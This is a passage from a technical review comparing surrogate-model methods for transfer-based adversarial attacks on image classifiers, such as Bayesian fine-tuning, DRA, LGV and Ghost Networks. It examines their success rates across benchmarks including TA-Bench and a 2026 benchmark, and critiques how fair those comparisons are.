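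The ranking also changed. RFA and DRA were the best surrogates under I-FGSM, but under the strong attack both did worse than a ResNet-50 without fine-tuning. Surrogates that already resist small pixel changes may benefit less from random changes to the image. If so, the extended Bayesian method, which trains for the same kind of resistance, might also lose some of its lead, but TA-Bench tests only the original version.

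RFA stayed ahead on adversarially trained targets under the strong attack. Li and colleagues attribute this to the surrogate and the targets having the same kind of training.

### A fine-tuned ResNet-50 or an ordinary transformer

An attacker can also simply download a different surrogate. With the strong attack, an ordinary ViT-B fooled its nine main targets 67.3% of the time, which is better than an ordinary ResNet-50 but worse than the fine-tuned one. On the 15 further targets, three ordinary networks overtook the fine-tuned ResNet-50:

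| Surrogate | Misclassified by the 15 further targets |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with Bayesian fine-tuning | 52.9 |
| Ordinary ConvNeXt-B | 57.5 |
| Ordinary BEiT-B | 57.7 |
| Ordinary ViT-B | 57.9 |
| ConvNeXt-B with LinBP | 69.2 |

ConvNeXt is a convolutional network that borrows design ideas from transformers. The 15 targets include larger relatives of all three architectures, such as ViT-L and BEiT-L, as well as relatives of ResNet-50, such as ResNeXt-101 and SENet-154. Eight of the 15 are transformers. An attacker who expects modern targets would therefore have done better choosing a modern surrogate than fine-tuning an old one.

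The best option may be to use a transformer as the surrogate and apply Bayesian fine-tuning to it, but TA-Bench didn't test this combination. Li and colleagues applied the surrogate-training methods only to a ResNet-50 and left newer architectures to future work.

The averages in the follow-up also depend on how similar the targets are to the surrogate. Two of its ten targets, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121, are closely related to the ResNet-50 surrogate, and the original Bayesian method fooled them 96.2% and 98.8% of the time. Without those two, the method's average success rate falls from 56.1% to 45.7%.

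### The 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues provide the main independent test. Their perturbation limit of 16/255 makes the attacker's task easier, but most attacks get only ten steps, which makes it harder. Attacks use momentum without random image changes unless they have their own optimizer. The targets are four convolutional networks, four transformers and five defences: an adversarially trained network, randomized smoothing, and three methods that clean the image before classifying it.

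Their ensemble comparison uses the four convolutional networks as surrogates, but the reported averages also include them as targets. The table therefore also gives separate averages for the transformers and the defences. Its first row shows results from a single ResNet-50 with momentum alone. The results for adversarial weight tuning and DRA come from another part of the benchmark and also use a single ResNet-50.

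| Attack | Reported average, 13 targets | 4 transformers | 5 defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary ResNet-50 | 38.3 | 22.8 | 31.5 |
| Ghost Networks | 43.9 | 24.7 | 34.5 |
| LGV | 58.8 | 44.6 | 44.1 |
| Four ordinary networks | 66.8 | 54.4 | 50.4 |
| Bayesian fine-tuning | 74.1 | 71.0 | 56.6 |
| Adversarial weight tuning | 74.4 | 74.5 | 60.5 |
| DRA | 86.4 | 82.0 | 82.3 |

Bayesian fine-tuning had the highest average success rate of the eight ensemble attacks. On transformers it beat the ordinary ensemble by almost 17 points, so its advantage also holds outside the original paper's experiments. Among the defences, it gained most against HGD, a denoiser, where success rose from 63.0% to 90.8%. Against the adversarially trained network, the rate rose only from 43.4% to 48.6%. Even the weakest attacks score about 38% against this network, probably because the benchmark counts every wrong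 answer, including those the network would give without an attack.

DRA's large lead in the 2026 ranking may depend on the simple optimizer, since DRA did poorly under the strong attack in TA-Bench. When Li and colleagues used plain I-FGSM with a budget of 16/255, DRA also beat Bayesian fine-tuning, by 86.6% to 69.1%. The gain from adversarial weight tuning varies even more between tests. It added 36 points to the ordinary ResNet-50 here, but only 3 points in Liu, Guo and Gao's experiments, which used about half the budget.

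The benchmark also includes targeted attacks, which run for 300 steps. Adversarial examples made on four ordinary networks led the transformers to output the chosen label only 0.6% of the time, compared with 40.7% for Bayesian fine-tuning and 38.0% for SASD-WS, a method designed for targeted attacks. SASD-WS also prepares a surrogate with a flat loss, using sharpness-aware minimization, and then approximates an ensemble of pruned copies. Over all 13 targets, SASD-WS averaged slightly higher than Bayesian fine-tuning, 42.2% to 40.5%. Both methods almost always failed against four of the five defences.

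### Whether self-ensembles lack diversity

Wang and colleagues conclude that self-ensembles, which are made of variants of one network, tend to perform worse than other ensembles because their members are too similar. Their main example is Ghost Networks. The numbers in the table fit this conclusion, but there are several reasons to doubt that similarity is the cause.

First, the attacks probably did not use the same networks. Wang and colleagues describe all the examples as crafted on four networks at once. Ghost Networks examples crafted that way should fool all four almost every time, as the ordinary ensemble's do, but they fooled ResNet-50 99.3% of the time and Inception v3 only 51.6%. LGV also did much worse on Inception v3 than the ordinary ensemble. Both look like attacks on ResNet-50 alone, in which case the comparison is between attacks using one architecture and an ensemble using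 four.

Bayesian fine-tuning, the winning method, is also a kind of self-ensemble. In the targeted test it fooled ResNet-50 97.1% of the time but Inception v3 only 39.4%, so it too probably started from a single ResNet-50. Evidently, an ensemble made from one network can still transfer well.

The short attack may also put LGV at a disadvantage, because with one model per step, ten steps can use only ten of its 40 checkpoints. Gubri and colleagues ran fifty steps. The 9.9% success rate for Ghost Networks against the transformer Swin may be an error, since an ordinary ResNet-50 with momentum reached 28.1% and Ghost Networks beat that baseline on all the other transformers.

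A fairer test of diversity would hold the architecture and the number of gradients fixed. Li, Bai and colleagues did this in the original Ghost Networks paper and found that adversarial examples made with thirty ghosts of one ResNet-50 transferred better than those made with three independently trained ResNet-50s.

### Gradients, training data and tuning

Many transfer attacks average several gradients at each step, and that alone can improve transfer. In TA-Bench, Li and colleagues compared three such attacks with simple baselines that used the same random changes and number of gradients. One of the attacks, variance tuning, adds noise to the image and computes 20 gradients per step. The baselines did better in all three cases, so the gains seem to have come from the averaging rather than the more elaborate idea behind each attack.

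They did not report the same check for Bayesian fine-tuning, that is, a comparison of M weight samples per step with M randomly altered images on the ordinary network. In their follow-up, random resizing nearly matched noise on both weights and inputs, but that test did not use fine-tuning, so it is weak evidence about the fine-tuned surrogate. The cSGLD and LGV experiments are easier to interpret because those attacks compute one gradient per architecture at each step by default.

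Wang and colleagues urge researchers to report the computation their attacks need, but the result tables in their 2026 benchmark list only success rates. OPS, an attack that randomly transforms the image and adds random perturbations, averaged a 91.2% success rate from a single ordinary ResNet-50, more than any method that changes the surrogate. Without gradient counts, the tables can't show how much of that lead comes from extra computation. Wang and colleagues also advise against ranking attacks from different categories, because an attacker can combine them.

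Unequal access to training data also makes some comparisons unfair. Bayesian fine-tuning is more fairly compared with LGV, DRA and RFA, which also require training, than with Admix or ILA++, although the amount of training can still differ. In the follow-up, for instance, Li and colleagues tested DRA with a ResNet-50 that DRA's developers had already prepared.

TA-Bench tuned every method on the networks that later served as its main targets, though with 500 separate images. Bayesian fine-tuning beat the ordinary surrogate by 8.6 points on those targets and by 5.3 points on the 15 further targets, which were not used for tuning. Tuning may explain some of the difference, but the further targets also include a larger share of transformers.

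The same architecture can come with different weights. Wang and colleagues point out that the current ResNet weights in torchvision, a widely used model library, were trained with stronger image augmentation and are harder to fool. They recommend these newer weights for future tests. Rerunning the experiments of 2020 to 2023 with them could change the success rates of the same attacks.
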